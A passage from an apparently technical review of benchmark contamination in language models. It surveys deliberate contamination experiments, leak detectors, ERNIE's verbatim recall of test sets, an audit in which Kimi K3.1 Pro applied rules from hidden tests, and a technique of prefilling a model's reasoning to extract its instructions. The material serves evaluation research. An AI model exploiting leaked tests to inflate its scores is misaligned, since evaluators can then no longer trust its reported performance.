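*Gaperon*, a paper from the French research institute Inria, reports a deliberate test of contamination. A variant called Gaperon-Garlic was trained on a final data mix that included the test sets of popular benchmarks, with the answer options shuffled. The 24-billion-parameter version averaged 81.1% across English and French tests, while a sister model that had seen only the benchmarks' training sets averaged 65.9%. On MMLU, the two scored 79.8% and 52.2%. Contamination lifted a model that trailed its competitors to roughly the level of Gemma 3 27B, which averaged 82.3%.

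But the 8-billion-parameter version did not match Qwen 2 7B until benchmark items made up 16% of the final mix, and larger shares meant several hundred passes over the test sets. Even then the model did not get every question right, perhaps because the rest of the mix kept it from memorising everything. With more than 75% benchmark data, it memorised the items so rigidly that a slight mismatch between the training layout and the test prompt ruined its score.

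The team tested the 8-billion-parameter version on four benchmarks left out of the mix. With 16% benchmark data, it scored 56.3% on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, compared with 39.4% for the sister model. The other three scores differed by less than 2 points. The CareQA gain may come from practice with exam questions or from medical facts in the leaked tests, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Either way, a good score on one unseen test does not prove that a model is free of contamination.

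Very small models can collapse on unseen tests after being trained on others. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with only 23 million parameters on nine of the ten tests in HELM-lite, a public benchmark suite. It scored 98.6% on GSM8K, above the leaderboard's best score of 95.6%, and 0% on the one test they had left out. Gaperon-Garlic already had broad abilities before it was trained on any test, so it could draw on them for tests it had not seen.

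### Reworded and equivalent questions

Experiments disagree about whether memorising one wording of a question helps with another. When Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the MATH problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, even their heavily contaminated models scored about zero. Those models were tiny and could not do the mathematics at all. *CleanScore* (2026) contaminated four models from different families with a hundred test items and found that accuracy on the leaked wording rose by 25 points relative to control items. Accuracy on paraphrases rose as well, so comparing a model's scores on original and paraphrased questions will miss part of the effect.

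Training data may also contain a reworded version of a test item rather than the original. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve a test item, even when the two share no wording. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, contained a function that does the same thing with different variable names and a different method.

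Developers usually remove leaked items by looking for shared text, such as 13 consecutive words or 50 consecutive characters, so they miss reworded duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' filters and other standard methods to the duplicates they had found. Together, these removed 10.9% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and 0.6% of the duplicates of MBPP problems.

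To find the duplicates, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They ran it on all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, took the closest matches to each test item, and had a language model judge whether each pair was equivalent. By this method, every MBPP item and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate.

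The CodeForces figure is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. With 100 pairs per problem, wrongly flagging just 1.4% of them would mark 76% of the problems as duplicated. In a hand-labelled sample, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, although a second model then rechecked the flagged pairs. The finding that 28% of the problems had a duplicate as their single closest match is safer, because even a 5.5% error rate could not produce it.

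Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. MuSR consists of reasoning problems set in short stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles. The last column is the extra gain from having seen an item or its duplicate.

| Benchmark | Training data | Gain on seen half | Gain on unseen half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
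| MuSR | exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | 0.6 |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates (most altered) | +21.5 | +21.9 | −0.4 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | 5.0 |
| MBPP | exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | 14.2 |
| MBPP | semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | 1.5 |

On MuSR, nearly all of the gain extended to questions that the model had not seen in any form. That is a practice effect as defined here, even though the training data consisted of test items. The worked answers in that data came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo 3 may also have learned to reason better about such problems. On MBPP, training on exact copies mostly helped with the copied items, as memorisation would. The ZebraLogic figures probably understate the difference, because Olmo 3 had already been trained on about half of that test.

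Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains shallow because scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, but the evidence for this is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the control test for MuSR, so an improvement might not have shown up. Training on MBPP duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another coding test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

They also tried a dose closer to what they had found in Olmo 3's data, with four duplicates of each seen MuSR item in every 10,000 training examples. After ten passes, this raised accuracy on unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, compared with the same training without duplicates. Calling this dose "realistic" overstates the match, because the rate comes from MBPP, MuSR has no known duplicates in Olmo 3's data, and the duplicates of half the test together made up 5% of the training examples. Part of Olmo 3's gap also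 arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

### A small old model against a large new one

These experiments make it hard to predict which of two families gains more from a leak. With the same training text, a larger model memorises more. But newer models also tend to read far more text per parameter, which gives them more opportunity to forget. The token counts that Meta published show how much this varies:

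| Model | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the Chinchilla amount |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | about 290 | 14 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | about 29 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | about 1,900 | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | about 210 | 11 |

If a few copies of a test were spread through the training data of all four models, Llama 2 70B would probably keep the largest gain, and Llama 3 8B might keep almost none. Contamination would then favour the older model and hide some of the newer one's progress. This prediction rests on experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is least certain for the two largest models.

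The number of copies is unlikely to stay the same, though. A corpus seven times as large, collected the same way, may contain about seven times as many copies, which would cancel much of the dilution. Developers of newer models also tend to add more question-and-answer data near the end of training, when the model has little time left to forget it. A small old model may also gain less from a leak on tests that require long written answers, because it may be unable to reproduce a solution it has seen only a few times.

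To estimate the difference in exposure between two families, an evaluator would need to know how many copies of a test item were in each model's training data and when in training they appeared. Most developers of open-weight models publish parameter counts and many publish token counts, but few release the data needed to determine the number and timing of copies.

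## Finding leaked test items in released models

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data have to infer from its behaviour whether it was trained on test items. This is easier with open-weight models than with closed ones, because anyone can read the probability the model assigns to each token, start its output in the middle of a text, and let it keep writing past the point where it would normally stop. Each of these capabilities has led to a method for finding leaked test items, and some methods give much stronger evidence than others.

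### Likelihood tests

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* used this tendency to examine 31 models on mathematics tests, measuring perplexity and n-gram accuracy. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text on average. It is 1 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and 4 if it gives each a probability of a quarter. N-gram accuracy is the share of short runs of tokens that the model predicts exactly. The results suggested that many models had trained on benchmark data, including test sets in some cases.

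Low perplexity on a test item is weak evidence by itself that the item leaked, because the text may just be easy to predict. Comparing raw perplexities across years is especially misleading. A newer and larger model predicts almost any text better than an older one, so the comparison would tend to make the newer family look more contaminated. A fairer method compares the same model's perplexity on the original item and on an altered version.

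*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) tests for leaked questions by reordering their answer options. It calculates the log-probability of a question in each of the 24 possible orders of four options and treats one value far above the rest as a sign of a leak. A simpler version only checks whether the published order gets the highest value, which would happen by chance for one question in 24, or about 585 of MMLU's 14,042 questions. Even a model that never saw the question may give the published order the highest value, because test writers don't order options at random. Numbers often run from small to large, and "all of the above" comes last. If a developer reshuffles the options each time a question appears in the training data, no single order will stand out.

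Detectors can also disagree about the same data. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) applied two detectors to seven recent models and a range of multilingual tests. STAMP compares a model's performance on the original items with that on nine paraphrased versions, and flags a model-language pair if the difference is statistically significant. The Data Contamination Quiz mixes the original item with four copies that have synonyms in place of some words, and records how often the model picks the original. Guessing would score about 20%.

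| Dataset | Combinations flagged by STAMP | Originals recognised in the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| Global MMLU (knowledge) | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| MILU (knowledge) | 0.0% | 21.7% |

With both detectors, PAWS-X and MGSM, both older datasets, show the clearest signs of contamination, and the newer datasets show little. STAMP's threshold would flag about 5% of clean combinations by chance, so its 1.7% for Global MMLU is no evidence of a leak. On Flores, a translation test, earlier methods had flagged all seven models examined, but STAMP flagged 1.2% of combinations. Uppadhyay and colleagues think the methods probably measure different things, since a model can be trained on a text without doing noticeably better on it. STAMP can also miss leaks when exposure to the original improves results on the paraphrases too, as the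 *CleanScore* experiments showed.

The quiz result can also depend on the dataset name in the prompt. Two of the datasets that Uppadhyay and colleagues tested contain the same 100 questions from GSM8K. Changing only the name moved the recognition rate by 1 percentage point for Aya-Expanse-8B and by 23 points for Gemma 3 12B. A difference of that size between two models may therefore have nothing to do with contamination.

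### Completing a truncated question

A model's ability to write the missing part of a test question is stronger evidence of leakage. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of mathematics problems and let them continue, taking the most probable token at each step. They counted a question as restored if the continuation matched the missing text exactly. They also checked whether the continuation contained the correct final answer, even though the prompt had left out part of the problem.

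Wu and colleagues focused on Qwen 2.5, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra mathematical training, and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B. MATH-500 is a subset of 500 problems from the MATH test set. AMC, like AIME, comes from a US competition. LiveMathBench is a collection that its makers update. Wu and colleagues used its May 2025 edition, which appeared after Qwen 2.5. The table shows the results for prompts with 60% of the question, along with Qwen's accuracy on the full questions.

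| Test | Questions | Llama 3.1 8B: restored | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: restored | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: answered | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: answered, full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 3.8% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 83 | 0.0% | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 14.7% |
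| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored more than half of the MATH-500 questions and none of those in LiveMathBench. The two tests differ in style and difficulty, so less predictable wording in LiveMathBench could explain some of the difference. The 2024 and 2025 AIME sets allow a better comparison because they come from the same competition. The model restored six of the 30 questions from 2024 and none from 2025. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the results on the larger tests.

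MinervaMath dates from 2022, two years before Qwen 2.5, yet Qwen 2.5 restored almost none of it. A model can evidently memorise much of one test and show no detectable trace of another test that has long been public.

Models can sometimes complete a test question they have never seen, because many AIME problems end with a stock request such as finding the sum of two numbers. When the prompt contained 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen restored the rest of five questions and Llama three, although neither model could have seen them. At 60%, neither model restored any, so a match from a shorter prompt is stronger evidence of a leak.

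The answers are harder to interpret than the restored text, because a model that restores a question may then solve it without having seen the solution. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had solved the restored MATH-500 questions at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would have got about 39% of the whole set right, but it got 53.6%. The extra 14 points may come from memorised solutions, from questions that it restored with a trivial difference in wording, or from leaked questions being easier than the rest. A few answers may also have been right by accident, because the check covered only the value of each answer.

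The base Llama 3.1 8B model's 2.4% on the same truncated questions is a poor comparison because it also failed on the full questions, answering only 1.6% correctly in this setting. The instruction-tuned version is more informative because it answered 43.6% of the full questions correctly and 15.0% of the truncated ones. It lost about two-thirds of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost only a quarter.

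A model that fails a completion test may still have been trained on the test items. When Wu and colleagues wrapped the truncated questions in Qwen's chat template, the share that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered fell from 53.6% to 20.2%, though the model itself hadn't changed. Tuning has a similar effect. Qwen3-4B-Base restored 21.8% of MATH-500 and 33.7% of AMC, but its tuned counterpart restored 5.2% and 0%. Tuning may have erased some of what the base model had memorised, or just made it less inclined to continue a piece of text. Comparing a base model from one family with a tuned model from another could therefore make the tuned one look less contaminated than it is.

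The test gives strong evidence that Qwen 2.5's training data included many MATH-500 questions. It doesn't show how many points of Qwen's lead in mathematics came from those questions, since training on similar problems would also raise the score.

### Test items that nobody supplied

In the completion test, the prompt contains part of the item that the model has to produce. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead looked for complete test items in the output of models that had been given no part of them.

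They examined four open-weight base models: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. Each has 280 to 310 billion parameters and uses 13 to 21 billion of them for each token. Baidu had compared ERNIE with the other three models when it released ERNIE on 5 November 2026, and claimed the best results for a model of its size, according to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026).

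The method relies on the worked examples that evaluators put before a question when they test a base model. After answering the question, the model would usually write another one in the same layout, but evaluators normally cut off the output first. Qin and colleagues removed every stopping rule, so each model kept writing until it reached a length limit. They compared the extra questions with the benchmark's test set, excluding the question they had asked and the worked examples.

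A base model can be expected to produce new questions in this situation, and some may resemble real ones. Qin and colleagues therefore adopted a strict matching rule. An item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the full question, all of its options or its passage, and the reference answer in one generated item. The comparison ignores differences in capitalization and spacing but allows no paraphrase. For programming problems, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program doesn't count.

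A single ERNIE output often met this standard many times. After answering the first question of MMLU's abstract algebra section, ERNIE wrote out the next three in order, with their options and correct answers. After solving problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, it continued with problems 67 to 70 and their reference solutions. Both ERNIE and MiMo reproduced the typo "examble" from problem 67. In one output on OpenBookQA, an elementary science test, 14 of the next 15 questions matched completely.

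The model also wrote the questions in the order of the test file, so its training data probably contained that file or a copy that preserved its order. A model trained on the questions from separate web pages would be unlikely to reproduce that order. This doesn't show that anyone included the file on purpose, since such files are in public code repositories.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
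|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MBPP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| MMLU | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are nine of the 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's figures are hard to explain without exposure to the test sets. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a few early copies of a test item left no measurable gain after a model had trained on enough new text. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) gives a pretraining total of 33.5 trillion tokens, and the released model had no later training stage. The test items therefore probably appeared many times or late in ERNIE's pretraining, although Bordt and colleagues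 used much smaller models of a different design.

WinoGrande is an exception to the rule that a match means a leak. It tests whether a model can work out what a missing word refers to, using pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always gets the easier cases; changing "easier" to "harder" flips the answer. A model given one sentence can produce the other even if it wasn't in the training data, and all four models have similar match rates on this test, so Qin and colleagues don't treat these matches as evidence of leakage. DROP, a reading test, may have a milder form of the same problem, because many of its questions share a passage and some are predictable, such as who scored the first touchdown. All four models reproduced 2% to 3% of DROP.

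The strict rule also misses many leaked items. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval problems but checks the code more thoroughly, and its reference solutions can differ from the originals. ERNIE reproduced the question text of 98.8% of HumanEval+ items but matched only 6.1% under the strict rule. Almost all the problems had leaked, but with the solutions from HumanEval.

The zeros don't prove that a test is clean either. MATH-500 contains a tenth of the MATH test set, so a model that had memorised the full set in order would usually continue with a problem outside the 500, and the search would count no match. The length limit also affects the rates. On MBPP, Qin and colleagues let the models write only 256 tokens, and ERNIE reproduced the text of 25.4% of the questions. On MBPP+, which draws on the same source and had a limit of 1,024 tokens, it reproduced 44.7%. The rates in the table are therefore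 best read as minimums, and comparisons between benchmarks are less reliable than comparisons between models on the same benchmark.

### What the Anti-Hack score measures

Qin and colleagues also wanted to know how much the reported scores depended on leaked items. They ran each benchmark normally, gave zero credit for every item on the model's leak list, and still divided by the full number of items. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

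| Model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last and puts Hy3 at the top. Five of the six pairs of models change order. Part of the loss is an artefact, because the corrected score also gives zero credit for WinoGrande matches, which aren't evidence of leakage. DeepSeek loses about 10 points on WinoGrande, which accounts for a third of the drop in its average.

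A bigger problem is that giving zero credit assumes that the model would have got every leaked item wrong without the leak. Suppose a benchmark has a leaked share *f*, and the model answers a share *a* of the remaining items correctly. Then:

> Anti-Hack score = (1 − *f*) × *a*

A model that answers everything correctly but has 80% of the test on its leak list can score at most 20%. The formula also makes it possible to recover *a* from the published figures. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.21 to 17.21, but only 19.9% of the items were left to earn credit. Dividing 17.21 by 19.9 gives an accuracy of about 86% on those items. The same calculation for other benchmarks gives:

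| Benchmark | Items on ERNIE's leak list | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on listed items | Accuracy on other items | Original scores of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 158 of 164 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.4 to 98.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 427 of 500 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99% | 97% | 88.4 to 95.8 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% of 1,319 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92% | 86% | 71.7 to 85.3 |
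| GPQA | 155 of 448 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76% | 50% | 47.5 to 50.9 |

ERNIE's Anti-Hack score of 3.7 on HumanEval means that it solved all six of the problems that weren't on the list. The low score therefore doesn't show that ERNIE can't program, though six problems are far too few to estimate its ability. On OpenBookQA, it did almost as well on the unlisted items as on the listed ones. On GSM8K, the difference is 6 points, and an accuracy of 86% would put ERNIE about level with the best of the other three models.

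GPQA shows a much larger difference. ERNIE answered 76% of the listed questions correctly and 50% of the others, the same as DeepSeek and MiMo score on the whole test. If the two groups of questions are equally hard, the leak added about 9 points to ERNIE's total. They may not be, and comparing the other models' accuracy on the same two groups would be a way to check. GPQA also leaves more room for memorization to raise scores, because none of these models gets much more than half of it right without leaked items.

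An evaluator could also drop the listed items and average each model's accuracy on the rest. ERNIE is then first again with an average of about 84, while the other three stay between 78 and 80. So the order of the four models depends on whether the evaluator counts leaked items as wrong or excludes them.

The second method is too generous, because items missing from the list may also have leaked. The MBPP scores are some reason to suspect this. ERNIE scored about 92% on the MBPP items that weren't on its list, while the other models scored 72% to 77% on the whole test. ERNIE may be much better at short Python exercises, or it may have seen many of the unlisted items too. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

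The Anti-Hack score is therefore a reliable lower bound on ERNIE's capability only if the remaining items are clean. It can fail, as on HumanEval+, where the strict rule matched so few reference solutions that ERNIE keeps an Anti-Hack score of 78.7, compared with 3.7 for the same problems in HumanEval. The HumanEval score counts known solutions as failures, while the HumanEval+ score gives full credit for problems whose text the model can recite.

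### Recalling the rules of a hidden test

In newer benchmarks, a model often completes a task with software tools, and a program checks the result against hidden tests. If the model states requirements that appear only in those tests, the tests have probably leaked. Qin and colleagues describe an audit by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research, who looked for such statements from Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still applied the old rule.

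Qin and colleagues then repeated the search on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. They used a language model to judge whether the agent had stated a requirement that appeared in neither the task nor its tools' output. They also tried the more direct method of writing the start of the model's reasoning so that it would go on to list its instructions.

| Method | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
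|---|---|---|
| Normal attempt | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Model asked to list its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

Individual cases can be ambiguous. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges, and K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. But choral writing has conventional ranges, so a model that knows music could name suitable ones without having seen the test. The count for K3 suggests that such guesses, or errors by the judging model, do occur. They are unlikely to explain a ninefold difference between the two models in normal attempts, and even less likely to explain why K3.1 Pro followed a rule that the task now contradicted.

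Unlike a model that has memorised an answer, K3.1 Pro still has to do the task, but it knows some of the hidden requirements it will be marked on. Because K3.1 Pro is a tuned agent, the leak may have happened after pretraining, for instance while the developer was training it on similar tasks. Qin and colleagues regard this knowledge as a sign of a leak and treat the base models' verbatim output as the stronger proof.

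### Models of the same year

The four base models in the comparison are similar in size, were all current in 2026, and could all have trained on HumanEval, which came out in 2021. Yet the share of HumanEval they reproduced ranges from 6.7% to 96.3%, and the share of OpenBookQA ranges from 0% to 85.4%. Release date can't account for these differences. The developers' choices about sources, filtering and repeated data are more plausible causes, but the models' output can't show which was responsible.

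Exposure to test items is hard to predict when comparing models from different years. In a comparison of Llama 2 with ERNIE on GSM8K, the newer model can reproduce most of the test from memory. If the newer model were DeepSeek instead, the same search for leaked items would find less than 1% of the test. A correction based on release year would treat ERNIE and DeepSeek alike despite this difference.

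Leaked test items in a base model also affect other people's work that builds on it. Baidu offers ERNIE as "a clean research baseline", meaning a single checkpoint from the end of pretraining on which researchers can compare training methods. But a method that mainly helps the model recall GSM8K solutions will appear to improve reasoning. Models that different groups build on the same checkpoint will also inherit its exposure to test items, even if those groups keep such items out of their own data.

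Developers could settle many of these questions by searching their training data and publishing the results, but few do. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 15 of them open-weight, and found that 87% included no contamination analysis. The three that reported one were all open-weight.

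## Testing old and new families on questions none has seen

An evaluator who can't search a model's training data can write new questions instead. A fresh replica is a new test that matches an old one in content, difficulty and format, and that none of the compared models can have seen. The evaluator runs every model on the public test and on the replica, with the same prompt and scoring code, and works out how far each score falls:

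> drop = score on the public test − score on the replica

If the two tests match well, capability, practice, format fit and scoring fit add the same amount to both scores. Subtracting removes them and leaves exposure and sampling error. A replica that is slightly too hard lowers every model's score, which makes a single model's drop hard to interpret. Comparing two families removes most of this error as well, because both take the same replica:

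> differential inflation = newer family's drop − older family's drop

### How much of a lead disappears

Suppose an old family scores 62 on the public test and 60 on the replica, while a new family scores 78 and 70. The new family's lead shrinks from 16 points to 10, so 6 points of the original lead are differential inflation. Practice also helps on new questions, and the replica does not remove that effect, so the remaining 10 points are not all capability.

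Each of the four scores has a sampling error. With 1,000 questions per test and independent errors, the standard error of the 6 points is:

> √[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 1,000] ≈ 0.029

The standard error is 2.9 points, so the 95% interval for the inflation runs from about 0.3 to 11.7 points. Even with 2,000 questions in all, the evaluator can barely distinguish the inflation from zero.

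Comparing the families question by question also narrows the interval here. If their results on each test have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the interval runs from 1.9 to 10.1. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many questions. With only 30 questions per test, a common length for mathematics contests, the standard error would be 17 points if the families' results were independent.

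### GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K

The best-known fresh replica is modelled on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. According to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), the company Scale AI paid annotators in the United States about $180,000 to write, solve and check the new problems, and barred them from using language models.

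Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that take the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one that takes as many. The new problems need only the four basic operations, and every answer is a positive whole number. Other annotators solved each of the 2,108 new problems without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further audit, 1,375 remained. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, and models do worse with large numbers, so the team removed problems until the sizes matched as closely as possible. The final test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

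Zhang and colleagues then checked in three ways whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. They paid 19 people who had not written any of the problems to pick the odd one out from sets of four GSM8K questions and one GSM1k question. These people succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, which is within sampling error of the 20% expected by chance. The researchers also gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. They solved an average of 4.07 problems on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, which suggests that GSM1k is no harder, although a test with so few people could easily miss a difference of 10%.

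The third check used models trained on data from before GSM8K came out. Such models should score the same on both tests, and GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX 20B roughly did. But the largest version of GPT-2 solved under 1% of the problems on either test, so it could hardly have shown a difference.

### Which open-weight families dropped

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 open and closed models. Their standard prompt put five worked examples from GSM8K's training set before each question. They repeated the experiment with a second prompt that used eight examples from outside GSM8K and a different wording for the answer. The table gives percentages for some of the open-weight models. The first three columns of numbers come from the standard prompt.

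| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9 | 47.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.1 | 11.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
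| Llama 3 70B | 81.7 | 80.6 | 1.1 | −3.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.6 | 24.6 | −1.1 | 0.5 |

The largest drop was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models lost points at almost every size and release, while the strongest closed models and the largest Llama models lost little or nothing. Even the models with big drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for instance, got half of GSM1k right. But its drop changed its rank relative to Llama 2 70B, which it narrowly beat on GSM8K and trailed by 4 points on GSM1k.

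Exposure to the test questions explains little of Llama 3's lead over Llama 2. Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 7B by 36.1 points on GSM8K and by 33.2 on GSM1k, whose questions neither model had seen. The differential inflation, which is the difference between those leads, is 2.9 points with a standard error of about 2.4, so it might be zero. With the second prompt it is −0.1. Between the two 70B models it is 0.3 points with the standard prompt and −2.1 with the second. Part of Llama 3's lead may still come from practice on similar questions.

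The second prompt reduced most of the drops in the table. Zhang and colleagues say the general pattern across families stayed similar, but the results for individual models are less stable. The long-context version of Phi-3 Medium dropped 4.4 points with one prompt and gained 0.5 with the other. Having memorised a question should help a model with either prompt, unless the prompt affects how well the model recalls it.

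Pythia is a useful control because its training data ends before GSM8K was published. With the second prompt, it scored 4.9% on GSM8K and 3.0% on GSM1k. A difference that large would arise by chance in roughly one comparison in 90, and the experiment included more than 60 models, so this one may well be chance. GSM1k may also be slightly harder for very weak models.

### Does a drop mean that the questions leaked?

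If exposure causes the drops, models with larger drops should also assign higher probability to GSM8K's text. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured the log-probability per character that each model assigns to the GSM8K test set. The rank correlation between this measure and the drop was 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract gives 0.36 as r², which would make the correlation 0.6, but the body of the paper reports 0.36 as the correlation itself.

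Several models don't fit the pattern. GSM8K was less predictable for the base version of Mixtral 8x22B than for any other model, and most predictable for its instruction-tuned version, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The text was also highly predictable for the Llemma models, but their scores hardly dropped. Their developers published the training data and found only a few GSM8K items in it.

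By contrast, Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model tuned for mathematics, lost 7.2 points, one of the largest drops, although GSM8K's text was not especially predictable to it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K's solutions reached it through the model used to grade its reasoning during training. They add that a score can also rise without a leak if developers collect training data that closely resembles the benchmark, or choose which version of a model to release by its benchmark score. A drop on a replica therefore measures how far a public score overstates performance on new questions, whatever the cause, while the direct evidence in the previous section concerns only leaked items.

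Strong models' scores may also drop less because these models can solve the questions without remembering them. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation over the idea that developers of the best models were more careful, partly because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop. Mistral seems unlikely to have removed test questions from only one model's training data. A small drop therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the test.

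### A later variant of GSM8K

The GSM1k results cover models from 2024 and earlier. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K in mid-2024, which leaves little room for a drop in current ones.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) produced new questions with less work in *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filling each one with new names and numbers 50 times. They could then measure how much a model's score varied across 50 versions of a 100-question test.

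| Model | Original 100 questions | Average of 50 new versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 |

All of these models are instruction-tuned. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues think the declines may be a sign of contamination, and also argue that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

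But a template is a weaker test of exposure than a newly written question, because a model that has memorised how to solve a problem can apply the same steps to new numbers and keep part of the benefit of a leak. The new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. In the paper's example template, the original answer is 14, while the new answers start at 85. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that models still calculate accurately in the wider ranges, so arithmetic is less likely to explain the whole decline.

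Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2 points on GSM1k with the standard prompt but nothing on the templates. It may have memorized solution methods that still work when the numbers change. The prompt may also explain the difference, since Mirzadeh and colleagues used eight worked examples with written-out reasoning. With a similar prompt, the model lost only 2.3 points on GSM1k.

### New contest problems every year

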